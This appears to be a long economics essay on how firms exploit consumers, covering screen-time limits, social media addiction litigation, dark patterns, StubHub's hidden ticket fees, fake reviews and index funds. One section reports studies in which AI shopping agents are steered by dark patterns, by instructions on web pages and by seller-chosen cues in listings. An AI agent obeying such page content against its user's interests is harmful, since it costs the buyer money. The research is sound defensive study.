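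People may therefore find limits useful despite the low take-up. Users can immediately override Apple's and Google's built-in tools, but because these tools are free, it is harder for other companies to charge for better ones. Allcott and colleagues had to exclude iPhone owners from their experiment because outside developers could not build comparable limits for the iPhone. A phone maker's control over other companies' apps may prevent an entrepreneur from selling protection that customers would pay for. People may also need more encouragement than an app shop provides. Before the experiment, only 23 per cent were moderately or very interested in setting limits, yet about 89 per cent of those offered them set a binding one at some point.

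Social media companies offer their own time-management tools, but a tool that worked well would reduce the number of adverts people see. A company without rivals would face the same conflict. Competition makes this conflict worse only if the time people save goes to another company's app, and the evidence on this is mixed. People who set limits shifted about half of the time they saved to other apps, but people who received the bonus showed no detectable shift.

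### Trials and investigations in 2026

Courts and regulators have recently begun to treat the design of social media, separately from what people post, as a possible source of harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held YouTube and Meta, the owner of Instagram and Facebook, liable for harming a young woman's health by making their services addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The woman, who brought the case, said she had become addicted to the services as a child. The judge let the $6 million verdict stand in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

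Larger cases ended without a verdict. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The deal stopped a federal trial before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify. By early November Meta, Snap, TikTok and Alphabet, which owns YouTube, had also settled in a second Los Angeles case (CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*). A settlement doesn't establish that the design caused harm, and one jury's verdict in one young woman's case tells us little about the average user. But the payments make features that harm children more expensive to keep, and the lawsuits put pressure on several rivals at once.

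The European Union has gone further by challenging the design of the apps. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, and preliminarily found the app's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July, it reached similar preliminary conclusions about Instagram and Facebook, and called on Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make recommendations "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

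In November the Commission challenged engagement ranking. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, focusing on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They concluded that videos about sadness or body image could be harmless one at a time but damaging in long runs, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for instead of how long they watch. Building feeds from interviews has proved difficult, which suggests that this change will be difficult too.

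These European findings are all preliminary, and the companies dispute them. TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the case against Meta as "contestable". If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying only on engagement to choose what children see. Like Britain's checks on gamblers, the law would apply to a company's rivals too.

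## Deceptive design in online shops

Unlike social media companies, online shops have visible prices they can cut, and buyers can compare several shops in a few minutes, so competition should protect them unusually well. But easy comparison also rewards shops whose first price only looks low, and each shop controls every page between that price and the payment.

A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users to choices they would not make if it presented the options plainly. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) reports most of the following kinds in real shops.

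- False urgency rushes the buyer with a deadline that means nothing. JustFab, a fashion site, showed a 60-minute countdown, but the offer was still available after it ran out.
- Hidden costs appear only after the buyer has put effort into the order. ProFlowers added $2.99 for "Care & Handling" on the last page.
- Preselected options take advantage of people's habit of leaving defaults alone. Cellular Outfitter added items such as a USB charger to the order unless the customer unticked a box.
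- Obstruction makes the choice that the company dislikes slow or difficult, as the FTC alleged about cancelling Amazon Prime.
- Nagging repeats a request until the user gives in, for example when an app asks to send notifications every time it opens.

### How common they are

Mathur and colleagues sent an automated browser to about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites. The browser put products in the basket and went on to the checkout, and the researchers searched the text it collected. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or 11.1 per cent of the sites, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. They also revisited sites every four hours for five days and found that 157 of the 393 countdown timers were false.

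Shops can get these tricks ready-made from outside companies. The researchers identified 22 such suppliers, two of which openly advertised features that allow deceptive messages.

The true figure is certainly higher than 11 per cent, because a text search misses anything that depends on colour or layout. It also seems to miss most sneaking, which covers hidden costs, hidden subscriptions and items the shop adds to the basket. Only 26 of the 1,818 cases were sneaking. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) collected 100 dark patterns, which AI agents found by clicking through live websites and people then confirmed. Of these, 45 were sneaking. The agents started partly from sites with known dark patterns, so the samples are not comparable, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

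Human inspectors find far more dark patterns. In 2024 the FTC and consumer agencies from other countries examined websites and apps that sell subscriptions. Nearly 76 per cent had at least one possible dark pattern and 67 per cent had several, according to *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025). These figures are probably too high for online shops in general, because subscription sellers have more reason than most shops to make cancelling difficult and the count includes patterns that were only possibly deceptive.

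### How well they work

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz published the best-known experiments in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They told Americans taking an online survey that they had been signed up for a paid identity-theft protection plan, then let them decline. When the choice was plain, 11 per cent kept the plan. A mild design, which recommended accepting and asked people why they declined, raised this to 26 per cent. An aggressive design, which also made people sit through screens of warnings before they could decline, raised it to 42 per cent.

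Less educated people were more susceptible to the mild design. The aggressive design made many people angry, but the mild one caused little backlash. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to avoid aggressive designs, but not mild ones.

Cuvin and colleagues tested people and AI agents on artificial websites, each with one dark pattern that a careful user could avoid. People fell for the patterns 31 per cent of the time on average. The table lists their results for each type of pattern alongside the number of cases Mathur and colleagues found.

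| Type of dark pattern | Cases in the 2019 crawl | How often people fell for it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency and scarcity (timers, "only 2 left") | 1,160 | 23% |
| Social proof ("14 people bought this today") | 325 | 18% |
| Misdirection (shaming, trick questions, pushing dearer versions) | 270 | 23% |
| Obstruction | 31 | 44% |
| Sneaking | 26 | 55% |
| Forced action (such as compulsory accounts) | 6 | 34% |

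The dark patterns that are easiest to count seem to be the least effective. A "low stock" message may even be true, and then it helps the buyer. The number of dark patterns is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do, and hidden costs deserve more attention than their five appearances in the crawl suggest.

### StubHub tries honest prices

StubHub, a resale site for concert and sports tickets, offers the best test of whether a firm can stay honest about its fees when its rivals hide theirs. Sellers set the ticket prices, and StubHub earns money by charging fees to both buyers and sellers.

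StubHub had learned from years of research and focus groups that last-minute fees annoyed ticket buyers most, according to the trade publication Pollstar. It tried "all-in" prices on baseball tickets first, then extended them to the whole site in January 2014. Laura Dooley (2023) later explained the company's reasoning in *StubHub Remarks for the White House Convening*. StubHub expected buyers to prefer all-in prices, which would give it an advantage and eventually force the rest of the industry to follow, much as Galles would have predicted.

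Rivals kept adding their fees at checkout. By Dooley's account, buyers assumed StubHub's prices also excluded fees, so its tickets looked expensive, and the company lost significant market share. Within months, some ticket brokers said their sales had fallen 15 to 50 per cent (Benzinga's *Checked Out StubHub Sales Falter After Eliminating Hidden Fees*).

*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment that StubHub ran on several million visitors in August 2015. Half of its American users continued to see full prices from the start. The other half did not see the fee, which was about 15 per cent, until checkout.

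Hiding the fee made people 14 per cent more likely to buy a ticket, and those who bought spent 5 per cent more. Together, these effects would raise revenue by about 20 per cent, close to the measured increase of 21 per cent.

People spent more because they chose better seats, particularly in the first four rows. If the fee is 15%, somebody willing to pay $100 in total should look for a ticket listed at about $87. If she doesn't think about the fee, she picks one listed at $100 and finds at the checkout that it costs $115. Many people gave up at that point, but fewer than a quarter went back to look for something cheaper. The better view makes up for part of the extra $15, but the buyer still spends more than she would have chosen to with full information.

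StubHub restored hidden fees for everyone on 1 September 2015. Hamilton (2015), in *Why StubHub is tacking on ticket fees again*, reports that the company kept all-in prices as an option in a preferences menu. In an example from Consumerist's *StubHub Backs Away From “All-In” Ticket Pricing* (2015), a baseball ticket listed at $39 came to $49.13 at checkout.

Gabaix and Laibson's curse of debiasing cannot explain this failure, because it applies only to charges that informed buyers can avoid. Nobody could avoid the fees that StubHub and its rivals charged, so a buyer who understood them would have compared total prices. But StubHub could not make enough buyers understand the fees, even though it displayed conspicuous notices that its prices included everything. This supports Heidhues and Kőszegi's suspicion that educating consumers is harder than confusing them.

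Experience did not protect buyers much either. Hiding the fee still raised revenue by 15 per cent among people who had visited the site at least ten times, compared with about 22 per cent among new visitors. After the whole site switched to hidden fees, buyers who had been shown them during the experiment paid just as much as buyers seeing them for the first time.

StubHub's experience is good evidence that a firm can lose customers by being honest when its rivals are not, but much weaker evidence that an honest firm cannot survive. StubHub lost market share during about 20 months of all-in pricing, but there is no sign that it was close to failing. According to Money, its competitor TickPick was already showing full prices before the law required it.

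Competition may not have been the only reason to hide the fee. The experiment compared two groups on the same website, so it cannot show how many of the missing buyers went to a rival and how many bought no ticket at all. A monopoly would have profited just as much from people who chose better seats because the fee was hidden.

### The fee rule of 2025

StubHub's managers concluded that only a law could make all-in pricing work, and the company publicly supported one. In December 2024 the FTC voted four to one for a rule requiring sellers of event tickets and short-term lodging to include all mandatory fees in every price they display. Fortune's *The only FTC commissioner who didn't vote to crack down* (2024) reports that sellers may still leave out taxes and shipping if they disclose them before the customer enters payment details. The FTC expected the rule to save Americans 53 million hours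 a year.

The rule took effect on 12 May 2025. SeatGeek and Vivid Seats, two of StubHub's competitors, switched to full prices that day. StubHub did not fully comply until three days later, and the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that it planned the delay. The National Football League was due to publish its schedule on 14 May, one of the site's busiest days of the year, and StubHub's plan left football tickets until last. That day it still advertised a ticket at $236, before another $59 in fees.

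According to the complaint, StubHub wrote in an internal document from June 2025 that its sales had first risen because competitors had switched to full prices before it did. It predicted that it would generally lose sales once it followed, because "Lowest lead-in price wins." StubHub corrected its price displays the day after the FTC sent a warning letter, and later agreed to refund $10 million in fees without admitting or denying the allegations (Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to Pay $10 Million for Failing to Disclose Full Price* (2026)).

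If the allegations are right, StubHub lost sales in 2014 by showing fees while its rivals hid them, and gained sales in 2025 by hiding fees while its rivals showed them. A firm in this position does better by hiding its fees whatever its rivals do, even if it would be content for everyone to show them. Akerlof and Shiller describe this kind of pressure, and a rule that applies to every competitor removes most of it.

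The rule changed what buyers see. Consumers' Checkbook checked the five largest American hotel companies and found that all of them displayed total prices (*New Federal Rule Bans Hidden Fees for Hotels and Tickets*, 2026). But the rule does not limit the size of a fee, and it does not cover other businesses, such as restaurant delivery apps.

There is less evidence about what buyers pay. Showing total prices gives ticket sites a reason to compete by cutting their fees. Yet StubHub told investors in its *FY2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) to expect it to continue keeping about 20 per cent of what buyers spend. StubHub estimates that it has about half of the North American resale market, so it may face too little competition for disclosure to bring its fees down.

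The rule does not seem to have done the company lasting damage. Its total ticket sales rose by 6 per cent in 2025, to $9.2 billion, and it says that it gained market share, though the letter lists the change to all-in pricing among the events that have interrupted the market's usual growth. *FTC All-In Pricing Reduced StubHub Demand*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the reduction in the North American resale market at 10 per cent, but it is unclear how Sacra arrived at the figure. A fall of roughly that size would be consistent with the experiment. It would not necessarily harm consumers, since some of the lost sales would be of tickets that people had bought only because the fee was shown late.

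### Backlash and designs that fail

A firm that tricks its customers may lose them later, and a ten-day experiment would be too short to show this. Some StubHub users objected when the hidden fees came back. One told ABC7 News that the advertised price should be the price she paid (*StubHub changes how customers view ticket prices*, 2015).

But Blake and colleagues found no sign that hidden fees drove customers away. People who bought a ticket with hidden fees during the experiment were 3 per cent less likely to abandon the site over the next year than people who bought one with the full price shown upfront. The comparison is imperfect because hidden fees also changed who bought a ticket. Limiting it to people who had logged in before the experiment avoids this problem, and shows almost no difference. Customers may have stayed partly because most other ticket sites also hid fees, and a trick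 that all the large sellers use does little harm to any one seller's reputation.

The best evidence that hidden charges can fail comes from an experiment at a German cinema by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues, as described by Blake and colleagues. More than 34,000 online customers saw the surcharge for 3D films either at the start or only at the checkout. Hiding it led more people to begin a purchase, but more of them dropped out when the full price appeared. The two effects cancelled out, so the cinema had no reason to keep hiding the surcharge.

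The two results do not necessarily conflict. Somebody going to the cinema has usually chosen the film already and has one price to accept or reject. A StubHub user chooses among hundreds of seats, and after seeing the fee she has to work out the full price of each alternative or take it to the checkout to find out. Hidden fees probably work best where comparing products takes effort, as it does for many online purchases but by no means all.

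### When software does the shopping

Much of this deceptive design depends on human impatience, but a growing number of people let AI agents browse, compare and buy for them. An agent could take every ticket on every site to the checkout and compare the totals, and a countdown need not affect its choice. If most buyers used such agents, a shop would gain little from hiding a fee, even in industries that the FTC's rule does not cover.

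The agents of 2025 fell far short of this. Cuvin and colleagues gave six of them tasks such as buying a bouquet for less than $30 on sites with dark patterns. The dark patterns succeeded in 60 to 79 per cent of attempts, about twice as often as with people. The agents completed almost every task on copies of the same sites without dark patterns, so a general inability to shop online does not explain the result.

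Agents were also vulnerable to different tactics from people. Claims about what other customers were doing swayed people 18 per cent of the time and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 89 per cent of the time. Obstruction worked on that agent 96 per cent of the time. Cuvin and colleagues suggest that agents are too inclined to follow any instructions on a page. Compared with people, agents did best against sneaking. The most resistant agent fell for it half the time, slightly less often than people did.

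Today's models are considerably more capable, but that may not solve the problem. Cuvin and colleagues found that dark patterns generally worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned for longer, although GPT-5 resisted them somewhat better than the older GPT-4o. Warnings in the agent's instructions only partly helped.

Sellers can also target AI shopping agents directly. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much a single sentence in a product listing is worth to these agents. If an agent is as likely to choose a $53 kettle described as a "best-seller" as an identical $50 kettle without the claim, the claim is worth $3. In the audit, agents responded to some cues but not others, and the effective cues differed between models. Sellers could find these cues with the same A/B tests that shops already run on people.

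Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes may not protect its user once sellers adapt. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, simulated two sellers of subscriptions with complicated fees. AI buyers picked the best offer 84 per cent of the time when they had a calculator and 69 per cent when they received each offer's verified total price. But an agent that seldom errs can still give sellers a reason to overprice if its errors are mostly on overpriced contracts. When Ning accounted for sellers' incentives, buyers were better off in the worst case with the verified totals (53 units) than with the calculator (33). That ranking is uncertain because it sometimes reversed when Ning recalculated it with different samples of the simulated contracts.

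The effect on shoppers also depends on whether the software makes the choice or only draws up a shortlist. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models shoppers who pay too much attention to whichever difference stands out, in price or in quality. Someone who would have bought a premium coffee machine when comparing it with a basic one may choose a mid-range machine if an assistant shows her that and the premium one instead, because the price gap now stands out more than the quality gap. She can end up worse off even though the assistant ranked the machines correctly and the premium one has become cheaper. An agent that makes the choice itself avoids this error but can still push prices up, because shoppers who undervalued quality had been forcing the better brands to charge less.

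## Online reviews and brand reputation

Perhaps the best reply to Akerlof and Shiller is that a firm that cheats its customers loses their future business. StubHub did not lose that business when it hid its fees, but a good reputation should be worth more where buyers can find out which sellers treat people well. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when a good reputation is worth enough to keep a purely selfish firm honest.

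### When honesty pays

Suppose a good kettle costs $40 to make, and a flimsy one that looks the same costs $20. Customers buy a kettle every year, cannot tell the two apart in the shop, and never return to a maker that has sold anyone a flimsy one. If good kettles sell for p, a cheat makes p − 20 once, while an honest maker makes p − 40 every year. At an interest rate of r, a yearly income starting today is worth (1 + r)/r times one year's payment, so honesty pays if

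(1 + r)/r × (p − 40) ≥ p − 20

This simplifies to p ≥ 40 + 20r. At 5 per cent interest, the price must be at least $41. The honest maker's profit of $1 a year is then worth $21 today, which is exactly what a cheat would make at once. In general, if c is the cost of the good product and c₀ the cost of the worst one a seller can pass off as good, the condition is

p ≥ c + r(c − c₀)

Carl Shapiro derived this formula in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), a draft of an article he published in 1983. Klein and Leffler (1981) derive a similar condition in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They assume that managers place no value on honesty, that no court enforces promises, and that customers tell each other about every cheat. Even with such well-informed customers, every maker would cheat if good kettles sold for exactly $40, because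 it would have no future profit to lose. Buyers would expect this and pay only $20, so nobody would make good kettles.

This is a problem for the view that competition protects buyers by driving profits to zero, and gives some support to Shiller's claim that narrow margins make phishing worse. But firms can keep earning the extra $1 even when others are free to enter the market. In Shapiro's model, nobody trusts a newcomer, so it has to sell its first good kettle for $20 and lose $20 on it. The later profit of $1 a year is just a 5 per cent return on that loss. Klein and Leffler add that a firm can also invest in advertising and other assets that would be worthless without its good name, so heavy advertising may signal that a firm has a lot to lose by cheating.

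Now suppose customers have only a probability d of discovering the cheating in any year, and the seller keeps cheating until they do. The necessary premium over cost becomes (r/d)(c − c₀).

| Interest rate | Customers always find out | 1-in-4 chance each year | 1-in-20 chance each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 | $4 | $20 |
| 20% | $4 | $16 | $80 |

A firm that expects to close soon, or whose managers care mainly about this year's results, behaves as if it faced a high interest rate. In the worst case in the table, a good kettle would have to sell for $120. Few people would pay that, so most would presumably buy flimsy ones. Infrequent purchases also raise the premium. If people replaced their kettles every ten years, interest of 5 per cent a year would compound to 63 per cent between purchases, and the premium would rise from $1 to about $12.60 even if every customer noticed the fault.

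Guarantees help, but Shapiro points out that a washing machine may have a one-year guarantee when its buyer expects it to last ten. Minimum standards help by reducing what a seller saves by cheating. If the worst legal kettle cost $30 to make, a cheat would save only $10, and every premium in the table would halve. But people who wanted a $20 kettle could no longer buy one.

### What stars are worth

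Review sites let strangers warn each other, which makes real customers more like Klein and Leffler's well-informed ones. Michael Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) measured how ratings on one such site, Yelp, affect the revenue of restaurants in Washington State. Yelp rounds average ratings to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.24 shows three stars and one averaging 3.26 shows three and a half, although they are probably about equally good. By comparing restaurants on either side of such thresholds, Luca estimated that an extra star raises revenue by 5 to 9 per cent.

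Ratings had this effect only on independent restaurants. Diners already knew what to expect from chains because of their brands, and chains lost market share as Yelp spread. Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, also used Yelp's rounding of ratings and found that an extra half star made restaurants sell out more often.

A restaurant that serves bad food to tourists who will never return can therefore now lose other diners through bad reviews. However, both studies measure how diners respond to ratings, not whether restaurants cook better as a result.

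Ratings also have to measure quality to reward it. In *Navigating by the stars*, the marketing professor Bart de Langhe and two colleagues compared Amazon's average ratings for 1,272 products with test scores from *Consumer Reports*. According to CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), the product with the higher rating did better in the tests only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When two products tested equally well, buyers tended to give more stars to the one that cost more or had the more prestigious brand.

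Ratings can still be useful. Buyers may care about looks or comfort, which laboratory tests can miss, and many of the products probably differed very little. But the sample included smoke alarms and bike helmets, which people buy mostly for performance that a laboratory can measure.

### Bought reviews on Amazon

If high ratings attract customers, sellers have a reason to pay for them. In 2020, Amazon sellers were recruiting reviewers in about 23 private Facebook groups at any given time, with an average of 16,000 members each. The reviewer bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller refunded the purchase through PayPal, sometimes adding a few dollars. Because the purchase was real, Amazon labelled the review as verified.

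Researchers tracked about 1,500 of these products. Around the time sellers began buying reviews, a typical product's weekly average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and its sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. Within two weeks after the buying stopped, ratings began to fall, and they ended up lower than before it started. Sales fell too, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 per cent. The newest products had the sharpest rise in one-star reviews, which counts against some economists' suggestion that sellers of good new products might buy reviews to get them noticed.

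Customers did notice the poor quality and said so, as the reputation argument predicts, but too late to make the first sales unprofitable. Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of these products' reviews, but half of the deletions took more than 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands. Klein and Leffler assume that a firm caught cheating cannot start again in the same industry under a new name, which is probably wrong for an obscure online seller.

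Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, used the same products to estimate who gains and who loses. Shoppers knew roughly how common fake reviews were but were bad at telling which products had them, and reading the reviews did not help. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that fake reviews raised the unit sales of the sellers who bought them by 27.2 per cent and cut those of honest competitors by 4.4 per cent. Honest sellers also lowered their prices, which partly offset the harm to shoppers. In a December 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues put the net loss to consumers at about 24 cents, or 1 per cent of the median price.

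The loss can be much larger when people see fake reviews and prices do not adjust. In an experiment by Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, 2023), fake reviews led people to choose worse products, at a cost of about 12 cents per dollar spent. Teaching people about fake reviews reduced the harm by 44 per cent.

A 4.4 per cent fall in sales hurts an honest seller but would not usually put it out of business. According to the 2024 draft, the sellers who bought reviews tended to gain more from them than honest sellers would have. The pressure to cheat therefore varies between firms, which is evidence against the claim that competition forces all of them to cheat.

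Amazon's incentives are mixed, because it earns money from the sales that fake reviews generate. The 2024 draft estimates that Amazon would lose a little revenue if fake reviews and the mistrust they cause both disappeared, while the 2025 version concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm Amazon. Even in the 2025 version, quietly deleting them is the most expensive policy in the short run, because Amazon loses the extra sales and shoppers who don't know about the deletions trust the ratings no more than before. Amazon evidently still tries to stop fake reviews, and says in *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* that it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fakes in 2025.

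### Reviews written by AI

Language models have made fake reviews cheaper to write and harder to recognise. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. Participants were right 50.8 per cent of the time, and language models did no better. Participants were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to believe fake negative ones.

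Nobody knows how many reviews on the internet are AI-written fakes. Pangram's *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* reports the results of running 30,000 reviews of best-selling products through the company's own detector. Of the reviews the detector classified as AI-written, 74 per cent gave five stars, compared with 56 per cent of the others, and 93 per cent came from verified purchases, according to TechRadar. Pangram sells detection software, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Some of the reviews classified as AI-written may also come from honest customers who asked a chatbot to tidy up their writing.

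Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for evidence of AI-written fakes without classifying individual reviews. They used 13.8 million reviews from the site Trustpilot to compare the weeks before and after OpenAI released new models or cut its prices in 2023 and 2024. If people were using the models to write fakes, reviews without a confirmed purchase should have changed more than verified ones. The share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified reviews, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points.

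Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI to attack their rivals, which would make sense if readers find fake complaints more convincing than fake praise. They also acknowledge that Trustpilot's filters may catch more of the fake praise. If AI had written many of the reviews, one might expect their text to have become more uniform, but it did not measurably do so. The attacks are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

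Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need reliable proof of purchase. The refunded purchases in the Facebook groups had already got around that.

Legal penalties can deter sellers who do not care about their reputation. In October 2024 the FTC banned buying and selling fake reviews, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation, and the British government announced a ban the same year. Buying a review costs a seller little more than the product given away in exchange. For a $33 product, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $52,000 fine would more than double that cost, if the authorities could find the seller and collect the money.

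### Faults that customers don't punish

Even without fake reviews, a seller loses business over a fault only if buyers notice it, remember it and blame the seller. Buyers usually do all three when a meal arrives cold, but many exploitative products don't give them such an obvious reason to complain.

Some harms appear too slowly for reviews to catch. If a sunscreen blocks less radiation than its label promises, a customer may notice when she burns that afternoon, but she can hardly trace skin damage twenty years later to one bottle. Her review will describe how the sunscreen smelled and whether it felt greasy. In the formula, d is close to zero, so no realistic premium would keep the maker honest.

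Parents rarely buy child car seats, and most never find out how theirs performs in a crash. TED describes a $300 seat that scored significantly lower for crash protection in *Consumer Reports* than a $50 one. A firm that charges a high price has something to lose, but this makes little difference if its customers never discover the fault. The testers could compare the seats' crash protection, which satisfied parents could not have done however many reviews they wrote.

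Buyers blame themselves for other losses. The New England gym members who paid $17 a visit had chosen the contract and then skipped visits, so they probably blamed their own laziness more than the gym's pricing. Few people would give a gym a bad review because they hadn't used it. Cardholders who pay late may also blame themselves, and the lesson fades within months anyway.

Cigarettes pose a deeper problem for the theory, which treats repeat purchases as a reward for good quality. A company that let its tobacco go stale would soon lose smokers to another brand, so it keeps the taste consistent to protect its reputation. But it might also lose them if it cut the nicotine to make quitting easier. Repeat sales of such a product partly measure craving, and the company can profit both from protecting its reputation and from keeping its customers addicted. High ratings can similarly mislead when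 a product is pleasant to use but bad for the user, which is one reason to be cautious about users' ratings of chatbots.

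## Index funds against high-fee active funds

Index funds, which are simpler and much cheaper than high-fee active funds, have been taking market share from them for decades. This is probably the best-known counterexample to Akerlof and Shiller's argument. Savers seldom notice what a fund charges, because it deducts its fee from their money and never sends a bill, so high fees should last if firms lose business only over faults that customers notice.

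A fund pools many people's savings to buy shares or bonds. In an active fund, a manager chooses investments in the hope of beating the market. An index fund copies a published list, such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. Because it follows a list, an index fund needs few analysts and trades little. Both kinds come as mutual funds, which investors buy from a fund company or through an adviser, and as exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade on a stock exchange all day.

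### Sharpe's arithmetic

The case for index funds needs little theory. Suppose that shares as a whole return 7 per cent in a year. Index investors hold the whole market in proportion, so they earn 7 per cent before costs. Active investors together hold the rest in the same proportions, so they must also average 7 per cent. Some of them beat the market, but only because other active investors fall behind it. Sharpe (1991) pointed out in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* that active investors also pay more for research and trading, so they must do worse on average after costs. At the average fees of American share funds in 2025, index investors would keep 6.95 per cent and active investors 6.36 per cent.

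Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, found a gap in the proof, which assumes that the market never changes. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and index publishers revise their lists, so index investors have to trade too, and active managers can profit from trading with them. Sharpe also counts amateurs as active investors, so professional managers could in principle profit at their expense. But Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010), in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, report little sign that expensive funds choose investments well enough to cover their fees.

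A fee of 1 per cent a year sounds small. It leaves a saver with 99 per cent of her money each year, so after 30 years she has

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

of what she would have had without the fee, whatever the market does. If she invests $10,000 and it grows by 6 per cent a year, she ends up with about $42,500 instead of $57,400. An index fund charging 0.05 per cent would leave her with $56,600. The more expensive fund costs her about $14,100, which is more than she put in.

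### Half the market in fifty years

In 1976 John Bogle's new company, Vanguard, launched the first index fund for ordinary investors. It raised about $11 million of the $150 million it had hoped for. Index funds held 19 per cent of the money in American share and bond funds in 2010, 28 per cent in 2015, 40 per cent in 2020 and 52 per cent, or $19.3 trillion, in 2025. These figures come from *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025* (Li, 2026), published by the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the American fund industry's trade association.

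Fees fell over the same period.

| Average yearly fee, mutual funds that hold shares | 1996 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| Active funds | 1.08% | 0.64% |
| All funds, weighted by the money in them | 1.04% | 0.40% |
| All funds, counted equally | 1.57% | about 1.1% |

The last two rows differ because expensive funds are still on sale but hold much less of the money. What investors paid fell by 62 per cent, while what the typical fund charged fell by less than a third. The *2026 US Fund Fee Study* from the research firm Morningstar (Evens and McCann, 2026) found the same movement of money, with the cheapest fifth of funds taking in $694 billion in 2025 while the other four-fifths lost $244 billion.

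### Why the cheap fund won

Vanguard gained by exposing overpriced funds, although Heidhues and colleagues' model implies that no company would. Vanguard's funds own the company that manages them, and investors own the funds, so the company has no outside shareholders to pay and can return any surplus as lower fees. Its founder, John Bogle, spent much of his career telling the public what fees cost them, which brought in customers without sacrificing any outside shareholder's profits.

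Vanguard is owned by its customers, but ordinary firms now charge similarly low fees. Charles Schwab, which has outside shareholders, ties with Vanguard as the cheapest large provider, and investors in each pay 0.07 per cent on average. Fidelity launched index funds with no fee in 2018. These companies can recover the money elsewhere. Schwab, for example, earns interest on the cash that its brokerage customers leave uninvested. Vanguard's ownership was probably important in starting the price war, and ordinary competition has kept it going.

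Vanguard's success is strong evidence against the claim that firms which refuse to exploit their customers cannot survive. It has prospered for half a century alongside rivals charging several times as much, and it eventually forced many of them to cut their prices. ICI's *Mutual Fund and ETF Fees Remained Near Historic Lows in 2025* (2026) credits competition for the fall in fees. As a trade association, ICI has an interest in that explanation, but it seems at least half right.

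Savers also often had someone else choosing for them. Many Americans save for retirement through a 401(k) plan, in which the employer picks a short menu of funds. An employer with thousands of staff has more reason to compare fees than any one employee does, and can demand a cheaper version of the same fund. From 2006, employees sued employers whose menus were needlessly expensive. In one case, *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that employers have a continuing duty to check the funds they offer. Since 2012, plans have also had to give savers standard information about fees.

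Brown, Egan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do Index Funds Have Market Power?*, found that fees for comparable index funds vary only about a fifth as much inside 401(k) plans as in the wider market. They attribute this mainly to clearer information. But employers had already removed many of the worst funds from their plans, so clearer information may explain less of the difference than they suggest.

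The way financial advisers were paid also mattered. They used to earn commission from the funds they recommended, usually through a "load", a charge taken from the customer's money when she invested. Cheap index funds charged too little to pay commission, so advisers had little reason to mention them. Most advisers now charge clients directly. Funds with neither a load nor a yearly sales charge made up 46 per cent of sales of American share and bond mutual funds in 2000 and 92 per cent in 2025, according to Li. Britain banned commission on new investment advice at the end of 2012. America never did, so a ban was evidently not essential, at least where advisers had found another way to earn a living.

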